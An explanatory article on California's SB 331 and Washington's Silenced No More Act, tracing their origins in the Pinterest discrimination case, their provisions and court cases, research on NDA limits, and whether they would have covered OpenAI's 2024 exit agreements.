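# The Silenced No More Act as a model for limiting NDAs at AI labs

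## How workplace NDAs led to the California campaign, 2017 to 2021

The Silenced No More Act is the name of two American state laws, California's Senate Bill 331 (SB 331) of 2021 and a Washington law of 2022. Both limit employers' use of contracts to stop workers from speaking about unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment and discrimination. Neither law mentions artificial intelligence. They became part of the debate about AI companies in May 2024, when exit agreements from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became public. People then asked whether such laws already covered AI workers, and whether the same method could protect warnings about dangers that don't involve lawbreaking. The California law grew out of the #MeToo movement and a dispute at the social media company Pinterest.

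### The contracts and why they work

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract or clause that forbids a person to reveal specified information. Employees often sign one when they start a job, and its traditional purpose is to protect trade secrets. Connie Leyva, the state senator who wrote SB 331, did not object to that use, and told a reporter for Michigan Public's *It Really Is A Gag Order* (2021) that Coca-Cola was welcome to guard its recipe. NDAs become a problem when they define secret information so broadly that it includes how the company treats its own staff. Most private employers in the United States now use NDAs or similar clauses, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*, and increasingly use them to keep workers quiet about bad experiences.

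A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, even if the criticism is true and reveals nothing secret. Truth is a defence to a defamation claim, but not to a claim that someone has breached such a clause. *SB 331 (Leyva)* (2021), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, reprints a standard example from a large corporation's employment contract, which forbids any statement, "truthful or otherwise", that may harm the company's business or image. Some of these clauses also fix in advance what the worker must pay for a breach, reportedly as much as a million dollars for a single remark.

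Workers may be asked to make the same two promises again when they leave. A separation agreement is a contract signed on leaving a job, in which the worker usually gives up legal claims in return for money or other benefits. Employers generally don't owe severance pay, so in exchange they also expect the worker to keep trade secrets and often not to speak ill of the firm. A settlement agreement ends a legal claim the worker has already brought or raised. It usually includes both an NDA and a non-disparagement clause, and campaigners call the result a secret settlement. The committee's example was the gymnast McKayla Maroney, who settled claims over sexual abuse by a team doctor. Her agreement reportedly exposed her to a $100,000 penalty if she talked about it. She did talk about it, and USA Gymnastics later indicated that it would not seek the money.

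Many such clauses would be hard to enforce in court. The committee thought courts would probably refuse to enforce the harshest penalties, and federal labour law already protects some discussion of harassment at work. But the committee added that even a "legally infirm" clause can deter victims and witnesses. A worker has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled, and the way to find out for certain that a clause is void is to break it and pay a lawyer if the company sues. Most of the clause's value to an employer lies in the threat of a lawsuit, because the company has little to gain from suing. Few former employees could pay large damages, and the lawsuit would draw attention to the accusation.

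There is some evidence for this, though much of it concerns noncompete clauses, which bar workers from joining rival firms. Prescott and Starr, in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tended to think their noncompetes were binding even where the law said otherwise, and that this mistake probably led some of them to pass up better jobs. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used survey data on 11,500 people in the labour force and found that workers with noncompetes changed employers less often, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. This is a correlation, and findings about changing jobs may not apply to making public accusations.

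*Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) examined reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers, after three states had barred employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct. The results support the idea that legal risk makes workers less willing to share bad news about an employer. They do not isolate the effect of a clause that was void from the start, because the new laws changed both what employers could enforce and what workers feared.

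### The STAND Act and the gap it left

In 2017, women accused a series of powerful men, including the film producer Harvey Weinstein, of sexual harassment and assault. It emerged that NDAs had kept many earlier victims quiet. California's Senate Judiciary Committee held two hearings on the subject in early 2018, and the Legislature then passed two bills on silencing clauses.

Leyva wrote the better known of the two, SB 820, the STAND Act (for Stand Together Against Non-Disclosures), which became law on 30 September 2018. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2018), the Act voids any clause in a settlement agreement signed on or after 1 January 2019 that prevents disclosure of the facts behind claims of sexual assault, sexual harassment, or harassment, discrimination or retaliation based on sex, at work or in housing. It applies only if the claimant has filed the claim in court or with a government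 agency. If the two sides settle before that, they can agree on full secrecy. They can always keep the settlement amount secret. The claimant can ask for anonymity, unless the other side is a public body or official.

The second bill, SB 1300 by Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, dealt with current employees. It barred employers from requiring workers, as a condition of employment or in exchange for a raise or bonus, to sign away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace, including acts unrelated to sex. But a separation agreement is not a condition of employment, because the employment is ending, so SB 1300 still let employers ask departing workers to stay silent.

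The STAND Act covered only claims based on sex, which produced odd results for workers who also had other complaints. Equal Rights Advocates' *ERA Co-Sponsors “Silenced No More” Act to end silencing of workers* (2021), a press release from a women's legal organisation, describes two Black women who raised claims of both sex and race discrimination against a large technology company and settled. They were free to talk about the sex discrimination but had to keep quiet about the race discrimination.

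The two kinds of claim are hard to separate in practice. If a manager underpays a Black woman and belittles her in front of colleagues, she may have no way of telling which part of the story belongs to which claim, and if she guesses wrong, she breaches her contract. The press release does not name the two women or their employer when it describes the case, though it also quotes Ifeoma Ozoma, a former Pinterest employee, in support of the bill. Mariko Yoshihara of the California Employment Lawyers Association later described Ozoma's experience in the same terms, telling the technology news site dot.LA that Ozoma had suffered discrimination "because she was a Black woman, not just because she was Black".

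### Ozoma, Banks and Pinterest

Ozoma and Aerica Shimizu Banks made up two thirds of Pinterest's public policy and social impact team. Ozoma had led the company's work against vaccine misinformation, and Banks represented it to the federal government. Both left in late May 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Pinterest Policy Officials Leave, Alleging Discrimination*. On 15 June they alleged on Twitter that Pinterest had underpaid them and that its human resources department had dismissed their concerns. Banks also alleged that her manager had made disparaging remarks about her ethnicity and that she had faced retaliation.

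Pinterest's public support for Black Lives Matter after the murder of George Floyd prompted Ozoma to speak out. She called that support "a joke", Reuters reported in *Two former Pinterest policy employees say they faced racism at work* (2020). She knew she was breaching an NDA and consulted a lawyer first. "If Pinterest decided to sue me, I would be bankrupted," she told Michigan Public in 2021.

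Pinterest did not sue. At first it said it had investigated and was confident it had treated both women fairly. Its chief executive later conceded that parts of the company's culture were "broken". In November 2021, to end a shareholder lawsuit that followed the women's allegations, Pinterest agreed to stop enforcing NDAs against former employees who speak about race or sex discrimination, as Engadget reported in *Pinterest will no longer force former employees to keep quiet*.

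The legislative record appears to overstate how long Ozoma waited to speak out. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that she did so about a year after leaving, and cited a news story that gave an even longer gap. Reports from June 2020 put the gap at about three weeks, and even dot.LA, which dates her departure to March, puts it at only a few months. This doesn't affect the legal argument, since the STAND Act didn't cover race no matter how long anyone stayed silent. But it makes her case a weaker example of how long an NDA can keep someone quiet.

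### SB 331 in the Legislature

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are the outside groups that propose it and campaign for it. Leyva was the author of SB 331. The first sponsors were Equal Rights Advocates and the California Employment Lawyers Association, whose interest in the subject extended well beyond one company. By April 2021 the committee also listed Earthseed, the consulting firm Ozoma had founded after Pinterest. Besides lending her story, Ozoma worked with Leyva and the two organisations to draft the bill, dot.LA reported, and then lobbied for it.

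To close the two gaps, the proposal extended the STAND Act's rule on settlements to every kind of harassment and discrimination that California's civil rights law forbids, including race, religion, disability and age, and applied SB 1300's protection to separation agreements. The sponsors argued that secrecy does the same damage whatever the ground of discrimination, because it hides complaints and leaves the people responsible in their jobs. The committee agreed that there was no obvious reason to treat sex differently from other grounds, and noted that an NDA can stop a victim from discovering that others have had the same experience. Force the Issue, a group that campaigns against forced silence at work, added that consumers and investors increasingly want to know how companies treat their staff.

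The committee listed 38 supporters, mostly unions, civil rights groups and legal aid organisations. One was the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, but AI played no part in the arguments.

Thirteen business and trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill, claiming that it would "essentially eliminate the use of severance agreements". They argued that employers would stop offering severance pay if they could no longer get a release from lawsuits, protection for trade secrets and a quiet departure in return, and that workers would lose the money just when they had no wage. The committee answered that employers would keep most of these benefits. They could still pay for a promise not to sue, protect their intellectual property and forbid criticism of anything lawful. For example, a restaurant could stop former staff from saying that its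 hamburgers tasted bad, but not from saying that it made them with spoiled meat.

The committee conceded the point about reputation. Under SB 331, employers could no longer pay departing workers to stay silent about unlawful conduct, which might make severance deals somewhat less attractive to employers. The analysis offers no data on severance offers, so the size of this effect was a guess. The opponents also predicted that employers would withhold money until a worker had filed a formal complaint, because the bill still allowed some non-disparagement clauses after that point. The committee reported this objection without answering it.

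Other complaints led Leyva to offer amendments in April 2021, which stated that a separation agreement could include a release of claims, protect trade secrets and keep the amount of severance confidential. Another amendment changed the bill's central protection. The first version covered disclosure of "potentially unlawful" acts, and the committee remarked that almost any conduct is potentially unlawful. The new wording covered information about conduct that the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful, a test that California's whistleblower law already used. Workers do not have to prove that a court would agree with them, but the protection still applies only to suspected breaches of the law.

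The large technology companies stayed out of the public debate. Pinterest and the other Silicon Valley firms contacted by Michigan Public's reporter would not comment. Veena Dubal, a labour law professor, suspected that no company wanted to be seen opposing such a bill, whatever it thought of it. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) dropped its opposition after final amendments on 16 August. Its *Final Status Report on Major Business Bills* (2021) lists the organisation as neutral, though the same entry includes the criticism that the bill "unnecessarily limits" severance agreements.

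The bill passed both houses by wide margins. According to LegiScan's *CA SB331* (2021), Leyva introduced it on 8 February 2021, the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 on 6 May, and the Assembly passed it by 58 to 13 on 26 August, ten days after the amendments that satisfied the Chamber. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 8 on 30 August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 7 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2022. Ozoma had told dot.LA after the final vote that she hoped it would provide "sample text even for other states". By then two technology workers in Washington, one formerly at Google and the other at Apple, were about to use it for that purpose.

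## What the California and Washington laws prohibit, and what followed

SB 331, whose wording Ozoma hoped other states would copy, amended two existing laws in different California codes. One amendment covers settlements of legal claims, and the other covers the contracts people sign when they start, keep or leave a job. A silencing clause that is void under one can be lawful under the other, so a worker first has to know which applies.

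### California's two sections

Section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure is the STAND Act's rule on settlements. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 331* (2021) extended it beyond claims based on sex for agreements signed on or after 1 January 2022. Once a worker has filed a covered claim in court or with a government agency, a settlement cannot prohibit disclosure of the facts behind it. A judge cannot order secrecy either, even if both sides ask for it. The section covers only harassment, discrimination, related retaliation and sexual assault, so it does not apply to settlements over unpaid wages or fraud.

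Section 12964.5 of the Government Code covers a much wider range of conduct. It protects information about "unlawful acts in the workplace", which includes harassment, discrimination and anything else the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. It keeps SB 1300's ban on requiring silence about such acts in return for a job, raise or bonus. The test is a clause's "purpose or effect", so a broad secrecy clause can break the law even if it never mentions harassment.

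The rule is stricter for separation agreements, where it is unlawful for an employer to include a clause that prohibits such disclosures, even if the worker was free to refuse it. This closes the gap that SB 1300 left for departing workers.

Any clause that limits what workers can say about workplace conditions must also include a carve-out stating, in substance, that nothing in the agreement stops them from discussing harassment, discrimination or other conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. A company can therefore keep a broad non-disparagement clause if it adds this sentence, and workers must then judge for themselves whether the carve-out covers their information.

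An employer that offers a separation agreement must tell the worker about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. The worker can sign sooner, but only knowingly and voluntarily. The employer may not hurry the decision by threatening to withdraw the offer or by giving better terms to people who sign early. The section makes silencing clauses unenforceable, but it does not specify what happens to an agreement if the employer skips the notice or the waiting period.

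Leyva's amendments let employers obtain releases of claims, protect trade secrets and keep the amount of severance confidential. Employers can also protect other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace. The California Civil Rights Department (2022), which enforces the state's employment discrimination law, published guidance almost a year after the law took effect confirming that employers can protect trade secrets.

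The last exception leaves a gap between the two sections. Section 12964.5 does not apply to a negotiated settlement of a civil rights claim that the worker has filed in court, with an agency, in arbitration or through the company's own complaint process. "Negotiated" means the worker agreed voluntarily, received something of value and had the chance to use a lawyer. Section 1001 applies to the settlement if the claim went to a court or agency. If the worker only complained internally or went to private arbitration, neither section prevents the two sides from agreeing to keep silent.

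### Washington's version

Chelsey Glasson and Cher Scarlett took the idea to Washington's legislators with Ozoma's support. Glasson, a former Google researcher, had sued the company for pregnancy discrimination, and Scarlett, an Apple engineer, had helped organise the #AppleToo campaign about working conditions at Apple. *Silenced No More* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, credits a group called the Silenced No More Foundation with championing the bill, and links it to the legislation California had just adopted. Trade groups "staunchly opposed" the bill.

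Washington's 2018 law on NDAs about sexual harassment and assault let employers include confidentiality terms in settlements. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, exceptions in that law ended when the Silenced No More Act took effect on 9 June 2022.

The Washington State Legislature's *Prohibited nondisclosure and nondisparagement provisions*, the Act's main section, voids any agreement between an employer and an employee not to discuss illegal discrimination, harassment or retaliation, wage and hour violations, sexual assault, or conduct "recognized as against a clear mandate of public policy". The conduct must be connected to work, though it need not happen on the employer's premises. The Act also protects disclosure of a settlement's existence.

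The public policy wording is the most open-ended part of either law. Washington courts already used the phrase in wrongful dismissal cases, where they look for the policy in constitutions, statutes, regulations and earlier judgments. The wording can therefore cover matters missing from the list, but a worker's own view that something is dangerous or wrong would not be enough. For the listed offences, the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the conduct was illegal. Read literally, the Act does not apply this standard to public policy, so a worker who mistakenly relied on that category might have no protection. A court could read it more generously, since the Act must be interpreted liberally.

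Washington's ban on imposing a clause goes further than California's. An employer breaks the law by asking a worker to accept a prohibited clause, even if the worker refuses, or by threatening to enforce one. An employer that does either must pay the worker's actual losses or $10,000, whichever is more, plus legal fees. The $10,000 is a minimum, although the law firm Emery Reddy describes it as a maximum. Someone who signed a void clause and stayed quiet may find it hard to prove any financial loss, so the guaranteed minimum gives workers and their lawyers a reason to sue.

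The Act also voids clauses that workers accepted before June 2022, either when they were hired or during their employment, but workers can recover damages only to prevent enforcement of those clauses. It does not affect older settlements of legal claims.

A company cannot avoid Washington's law by choosing another state's law in the contract, because Washington law governs any NDA or non-disparagement clause that a Washington resident signs with an employer. A separate California statute has a similar effect by barring employers from requiring people who work mainly in California to accept another state's law, according to *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026).

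| | California: settlements (section 1001) | California: employment and separation agreements (section 12964.5) | Washington (RCW 49.44.211) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Harassment, discrimination, related retaliation, sexual assault | Any workplace conduct the employee has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful | Listed offences, plus conduct against a clear mandate of public policy |
| Agreements | Settlements of claims filed in court or with an agency | Contracts required for a job, raise or bonus; separation agreements | Any agreement between employer and employee, including settlements |
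| People covered | Parties to the claim, including some housing claims | Current and former employees | Current, former and prospective employees; independent contractors |
| Ban on imposing a clause | The clause is prohibited and void | Unlawful to require it during employment or include it in a separation agreement | Unlawful to request it, require it or try to enforce it |
| Remedy | No court will enforce the clause | Clause unenforceable; imposing it is an unlawful employment practice, with no fixed sum | Actual losses or $10,000, whichever is more, plus legal fees |
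| Exceptions | Amount paid; claimant's identity, at the claimant's request | Amount of severance; trade secrets; releases; negotiated settlements of civil rights claims | Amount paid; trade secrets and confidential information not involving illegal acts |

### Company promises and the federal law

The campaigners also pressured companies directly. In 2021 Nia Impact Capital, an investment firm, worked with Ozoma on a shareholder proposal that asked Apple to report on the risks of using contracts to conceal harassment and discrimination. To keep the proposal off the ballot, Apple told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, that it did not restrict workers' freedom to speak about unlawful conduct. Scarlett disputed this, pointing to the separation agreement Apple had offered her. The regulator sided with the investors, and in March 2022 the proposal won about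 half the votes cast. Later that year Apple promised not to use contract clauses to stop workers from talking about harassment, discrimination and other unlawful conduct.

In 2020, before either Act existed, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to limit its use of NDAs. It did so to settle shareholder lawsuits over its handling of sexual harassment. Such promises can help workers in states without such a law. But a company can change its policy, and a policy alone does not give an employee who receives a forbidden clause a $10,000 claim.

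Congress passed a much narrower measure, the Speak Out Act, in late 2022. It makes NDAs and non-disparagement clauses unenforceable in disputes over sexual assault and sexual harassment, but only if the worker signed before the dispute arose. It therefore covers a clause in a contract signed on the first day of work but not one in a later settlement. It does not cover race discrimination, wage violations or other unlawful conduct. The Act also does not ban employers from imposing these clauses, so an employer can leave unenforceable wording in its contracts and rely on workers not knowing the law.

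Stanford Law School (2026) counts sixteen states that restrict secret settlements. Most of the laws on its list date from 2018 to 2020, so SB 331 cannot have been their model. Only Washington, Maine, Hawaii and Utah passed theirs later, and of those four laws, just Washington's has a documented link to the California campaign.

### The laws in court

Much of the litigation has been about procedure. In *Hamilton v. Unruly Agency* (2025), two former account managers at an agency for OnlyFans models sued in Los Angeles over unpaid wages. The agency replied that each had signed a $5,000 severance agreement releasing all claims. The workers said the agency had trapped them in a conference room until they signed, and argued that the agreements were unenforceable because they had received and signed them on the same day.

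In a tentative ruling, the judge declined to dismiss the agency's claim at the start on the basis of that argument. The employer has to offer five business days, but the worker does not have to use them. Whether these workers had signed freely was a factual question to be decided later. The dispute was about a release of claims, not a silencing clause, but the ruling bears on any separation agreement in California. A worker who signs under pressure may have to prove the pressure in court before the waiting period helps them.

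Washington's fixed damages have attracted larger cases. Droke and Goldstein (2025), in *Rising Class Actions in Washington State Over Employee Handbooks*, warned employers about a lawsuit over a handbook that required staff to keep information about possible discrimination or harassment confidential. In December 2024 the court certified a class, which allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of everyone affected, but it did not decide whether the handbook broke the law. Class actions make such clauses riskier for employers, who could owe $10,000 for each person who received the handbook. For 1,000 employees, that would come to $10 million before legal fees.

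Technology companies have also faced claims under the Act. Kelly Stonelake, a former marketing employee at Meta, included a retaliation claim under it in *Stonelake v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. The Act forbids employers to punish people for discussing the conduct it covers, so a worker can use it without having signed an NDA. In *Master Builders Association et al v. Colleen Flynn*, a case recorded by the public affairs broadcaster TVW, an employer appealed after a judge refused to send a former employee's claims under the Act to arbitration. Whether such claims go to arbitration matters in practice because arbitration takes place in private.

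### What changed when states narrowed NDAs

The best evidence on whether such laws make people speak comes from three earlier laws that took effect in 2019 or 2020: California's SB 1300, which SB 331 later extended, and similar laws in New Jersey and Illinois. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) combined about 3.7 million Glassdoor reviews, written between January 2015 and June 2021, with a survey of 33,000 workers. The survey showed how common NDAs were in each industry, from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional services.

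The researchers compared ratings before and after each law, between industries with many and few NDAs, and between states that had and had not changed their rules. They combined these three comparisons because the same states were also passing other laws against harassment, which would have made a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. If NDAs had been holding back criticism, ratings should have fallen most where NDAs were common and the law had changed.

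Ratings fell by an estimated 0.27 stars more in an industry where every worker had an NDA than in one where nobody did. NDAs covered about 60% of workers on average, so the average drop was about 0.16 stars (0.27 × 0.6), or nearly 5% of the average rating of about 3.5 out of 5. Among reviewers who gave three stars or fewer, the share who hid their job title fell by about 23%, which suggests that they were less afraid of being identified.

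The version published in 2026 has similar results. According to the Upjohn Institute, average ratings fell by about 6%, mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and workers wrote longer lists of their employers' faults but not of their merits. The increase in harassment mentions is small in absolute terms. Only 1.9% of reviews in the 2022 draft mentioned harassment, so a 24% rise would mean about one extra mention in every 200 reviews.

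The study also cannot show what SB 331 and Washington's Act added, because its data end before they took effect. It has data on how common NDAs were in an industry, but not on whether a particular reviewer had signed one. It cannot distinguish the effect of employers rewriting their contracts from that of workers hearing about the new rules. News coverage of NDAs explained roughly a fifth of the fall in ratings, and the Weinstein scandal had produced a similar but temporary fall before any of the laws existed. Complaints to federal agencies about harassment and workplace safety rose too, but those estimates were less certain.

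Ratings fell for pay, career opportunities and management as well as overall, although the new laws protected only speech about unlawful acts. This is especially relevant to warnings about lawful conduct, because workers may have felt freer to criticise in general once a lawsuit seemed less likely. That would fit the idea that people bound by a broad NDA avoid the whole subject because they cannot tell what they are legally allowed to say.

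Research on other outcomes is more recent. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that companies received more press coverage after states weakened NDAs, and that the articles were more negative and moved share prices more. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that workplaces became safer and employers filled vacancies faster. This suggests that some firms responded to the exposure by fixing problems.

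Chen and colleagues found that startups hired about 8% fewer women after their states weakened NDAs over sexual harassment. They followed more than 50,000 venture-backed startups from 2014 to 2022 and compared those in states with such laws to those elsewhere. The decline was concentrated among junior women, and in small or male-dominated firms. The same startups showed no such decline when hiring outside their home states, which suggests that the laws caused it. The researchers think employers came to see junior women as a legal risk. The effect was not uniformly bad for women, since the same firms also promoted more women to management and lost more male managers. The study includes California because of the STAND Act, so the separate effect of SB 331 is unknown.

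### Do the laws weaken workers in settlement talks?

An employer that settles a claim is partly paying for the worker's silence. If workers can no longer sell that silence, employers may offer less or contest the claim instead of settling. The business groups that opposed SB 331 made this argument about severance pay, but it is more persuasive for settlements, where the worker has a specific accusation that the company wants to keep quiet.

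A gap between the two sections of California's law weakens the objection. A worker who has complained internally can still offer the employer full secrecy, but only until the claim reaches a court or agency. Pointing out that deadline could give the worker a stronger bargaining position than before the law. However, employers can also use the gap to keep a harassment case hidden by settling it early, which is the practice the campaigners wanted to end. In Washington, employers cannot buy silence about the listed offences at any stage, so the objection is most likely to hold there.

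Employers in both states still have good reasons to settle. They avoid legal fees and the risk of a large award, and they can keep the amount secret. A trial would also usually publicize an accusation more than a former employee could. Still, some claimants probably receive less when they can't promise silence, since the hiring results suggest that startups saw the loss of secrecy as a real disadvantage. Neither Sockin and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured settlement payments, which are hard to study because both laws allow the parties to hide them.

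The laws can be defended even if they lower the payments claimants receive. As Sockin and colleagues point out, an NDA also affects people who had no part in the agreement, such as job seekers who might have stayed away from a bad employer. Warning them may mean that claimants receive less money. The objection about lower payments is much weaker for NDAs signed at the start of a job, because new employees do not yet know what they might be agreeing to hide and can hardly negotiate a fair price for it.

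## OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024 and whether the laws covered them

OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company in return for keeping their vested equity, a share in its value that they had already earned. It paid them nothing new for the promise. The news site Vox revealed the arrangement on 17 May 2024 in Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), and published a second report with copies of the documents five days later.

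### What departing employees had to sign

OpenAI's exit paperwork consisted of a letter and a contract. In one version, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested "units", its term for their equity. The contract, headed "General Release", listed those units as the only thing the employee would receive in return for signing.

The release also contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred employees who signed from making "derogatory statements" to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The clause had no exception for true statements and no end date. Employees also had to keep the contract's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except close family and professional advisers, so they couldn't tell anyone else why they were staying quiet. If they broke either promise, they could lose the equity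 and owe damages and legal costs.

The 60 days stated in the letter were misleading, because the contract expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to review it, OpenAI replied that it needed a signature within seven days. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". Vox reported that most people gave in.

One departing employee who refused to sign and hired a lawyer then received a different threat. The new documents said that anyone who didn't sign would be excluded from tender offers, which are equity sales organised by the company. OpenAI is a private company, so its staff can usually sell their equity only at these sales. Anyone excluded would still own the equity but might never be able to sell it.

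### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and did not sign the exit agreement. On 11 May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. He kept his right to criticise the company, but a confidentiality agreement from when he joined still applied.

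The day after Piper's first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents of the company that held the equity, which gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel it or block its sale. The threat to employees' equity clearly went beyond a form letter from human resources, though Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read every clause.

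On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI also released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses and promised to drop the clause from its standard exit paperwork. The company did not release those with mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee.

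Under the contract, only a document signed by both sides could change its terms, so it was unclear whether OpenAI's one-sided release messages had legal force. Even so, OpenAI would probably have struggled to sue someone it had told in writing they were free to speak. AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release, out of perhaps more than 500 who signed. That is weak evidence that the rest remained bound, since the secrecy clause discouraged people from mentioning the subject at all. One former employee asked OpenAI for permission before revealing that the agreement had existed.

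### Testing the contract against California's law

OpenAI's equity threat predated SB 331, and employees who left before 2022 lacked the protections the law later added. The relevant rules for the 2024 contract are those on separation agreements in California Government Code § 12964.5.

OpenAI could not easily have relied on the exception for negotiated settlements. OpenAI worded the contract as a settlement of "any and all claims", but the exception applies only if the worker has already filed a civil rights claim, and an ordinary resignation involves no such claim.

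The non-disparagement clause was broad enough to stop a former employee from telling a journalist about unlawful conduct, a restriction that section 12964.5 forbids. OpenAI's exceptions let employees discuss sexual harassment or abuse, give information to government agencies and exercise "protected rights" that no contract can waive. But the exceptions did not clearly permit them to speak publicly about race discrimination, the same omission that had prompted the campaign for SB 331. OpenAI could argue that "protected rights" included the rights under section 12964.5, but a reader would need to know the statute to understand the exception that way.

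The carve-out that the law requires would have made this plain, but OpenAI's contract contained nothing close to it, and that omission is the clearest breach.

Leaving it out could have large consequences. The section makes "any provision in violation" unenforceable, so a court could treat the whole non-disparagement clause as void, even for criticism of lawful conduct. Or it could free the employee only to discuss unlawful acts, especially since the contract provided that if one part was invalid the rest would survive. Sarah Wynn-Williams's lawsuit against Meta involves a similar mixture of subjects, as her memoir of her time as a Facebook executive combined allegations of sexual harassment with claims about the company's dealings with China. *A Former Facebook Executive Is Suing Meta Over Their Silencing and Retaliation* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) presents the case as a test of whether the limits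 on NDAs that followed #MeToo are still effective.

The seven-day deadline is harder to judge. Seven days usually include the five business days that the law requires, but not if one of the weekdays is a public holiday. The period must also be "reasonable", and a week is short for a complicated contract with millions of dollars at stake. In the contract, employees acknowledged that OpenAI had advised them to consult a lawyer, which may satisfy the duty to tell them of their right to consult one.

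Section 12964.5 doesn't address the threat to vested equity. General contract law offers a better argument, which a lawyer set out in a 2024 online post, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*. A company can't normally impose new terms without giving something new in exchange, and these employees already had a right to their equity. OpenAI could answer that the equity had always depended on signing a general release. The lawyer argued that a general release ordinarily means giving up legal claims, and that nobody would expect it to include a lifelong ban on criticism. The lawyer was not licensed in California and had not seen the contracts, but the published version of them fits the argument well.

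### Three statements by a departing researcher

Suppose a researcher who signed this contract in early 2024 now wants to say publicly that (a) a manager harassed her, (b) the company broke a law, and (c) a product the company can legally launch is dangerously under-tested.

| Statement | OpenAI's own exceptions | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A manager harassed her | Allowed if the harassment was sexual | Protected | Protected |
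| (b) The company broke a law | Clearly allowed only in reports to agencies | Protected if she has reasonable cause to believe it | Protected for the listed offences; otherwise only through public policy |
| (c) A lawful launch is under-tested | Not allowed | Not protected | Probably not protected |

Both laws were written to protect speech like statement (a). If the researcher lived in Washington, that state's law would apply even though the contract specified California law, and OpenAI could owe her at least $10,000 for asking her to sign.

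In California a reasonable belief is enough for (b), but the law refers to unlawful acts "in the workplace". If she accused OpenAI of misleading investors or infringing copyright, the company could argue that this wasn't a workplace matter. The definition also includes "any other conduct" she reasonably believes is unlawful, which supports her side. She would have a harder case in Washington, because the offences listed in its law mostly concern how employers treat workers.

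Statement (c) falls outside California's law because she believes the launch is dangerous, not that it is illegal. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives a real example of such a concern: employees' complaints that OpenAI had rushed the testing of its GPT-4 Omni model. A statement based on the same facts could be protected if the company had lied to customers about the tests, which might be fraud, or if a statute had required the tests. Protection for safety warnings therefore depends heavily on what the law already requires of AI companies.

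Even if the missing carve-out made the whole non-disparagement clause void, OpenAI's confidentiality clause would still be an obstacle for the researcher. It covered the company's data, policies and practices, and California lets employers protect confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts. She could say she thought the testing was inadequate, but she might not be able to publish the internal results she would need to persuade anyone.

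Washington's wording on conduct against "a clear mandate of public policy" gives (c) a slightly better chance. In *Gardner v. Loomis Armored* (1996), the Washington Supreme Court recognised a public policy in favour of saving lives when it sided with an armoured-truck driver fired for leaving his truck to help a woman threatened with a knife. A researcher could argue that releasing a dangerous product violates the same policy.

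However, the driver was responding to an immediate threat to a particular person, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI product is dangerous. The researcher would need a statute, regulation or judgment that clearly condemned the launch, and if she had one, she would be close to making statement (b). She would also have to show that the conduct was connected to work, as the Act requires, even though it would mainly harm the public.

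### The Acts in the 2024 debate

The Silenced No More Acts hardly came up in the public debate about OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 one comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about AI risk, cited section 12964.5 as a possible way to challenge the agreements. The commenter added that the section did not cover calling OpenAI's research unsafe unless the speaker believed it amounted to something like criminal endangerment. The lawyer who asked others to examine the contracts had not researched any state statute.

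Ozoma does not appear to have commented publicly on OpenAI's agreements. Her later campaigning on AI, covered in The Maybe's *Meet the Mom Winning Against AI in Schools w/ Ifeoma Ozoma*, concerns reading software in New Mexico's schools. There is little sign that the Acts or their campaigners influenced OpenAI's retreat, which followed bad publicity and anger among its staff.

The same forum comment mentioned *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 decision in which the National Labor Relations Board held that a Michigan hospital had broken the law by offering furloughed workers severance agreements with broad secrecy and non-disparagement clauses. The offer itself was illegal, as it is under Washington's Act. But federal labour law protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, so it might not cover a warning about a product's danger to the public. It also excludes supervisors.

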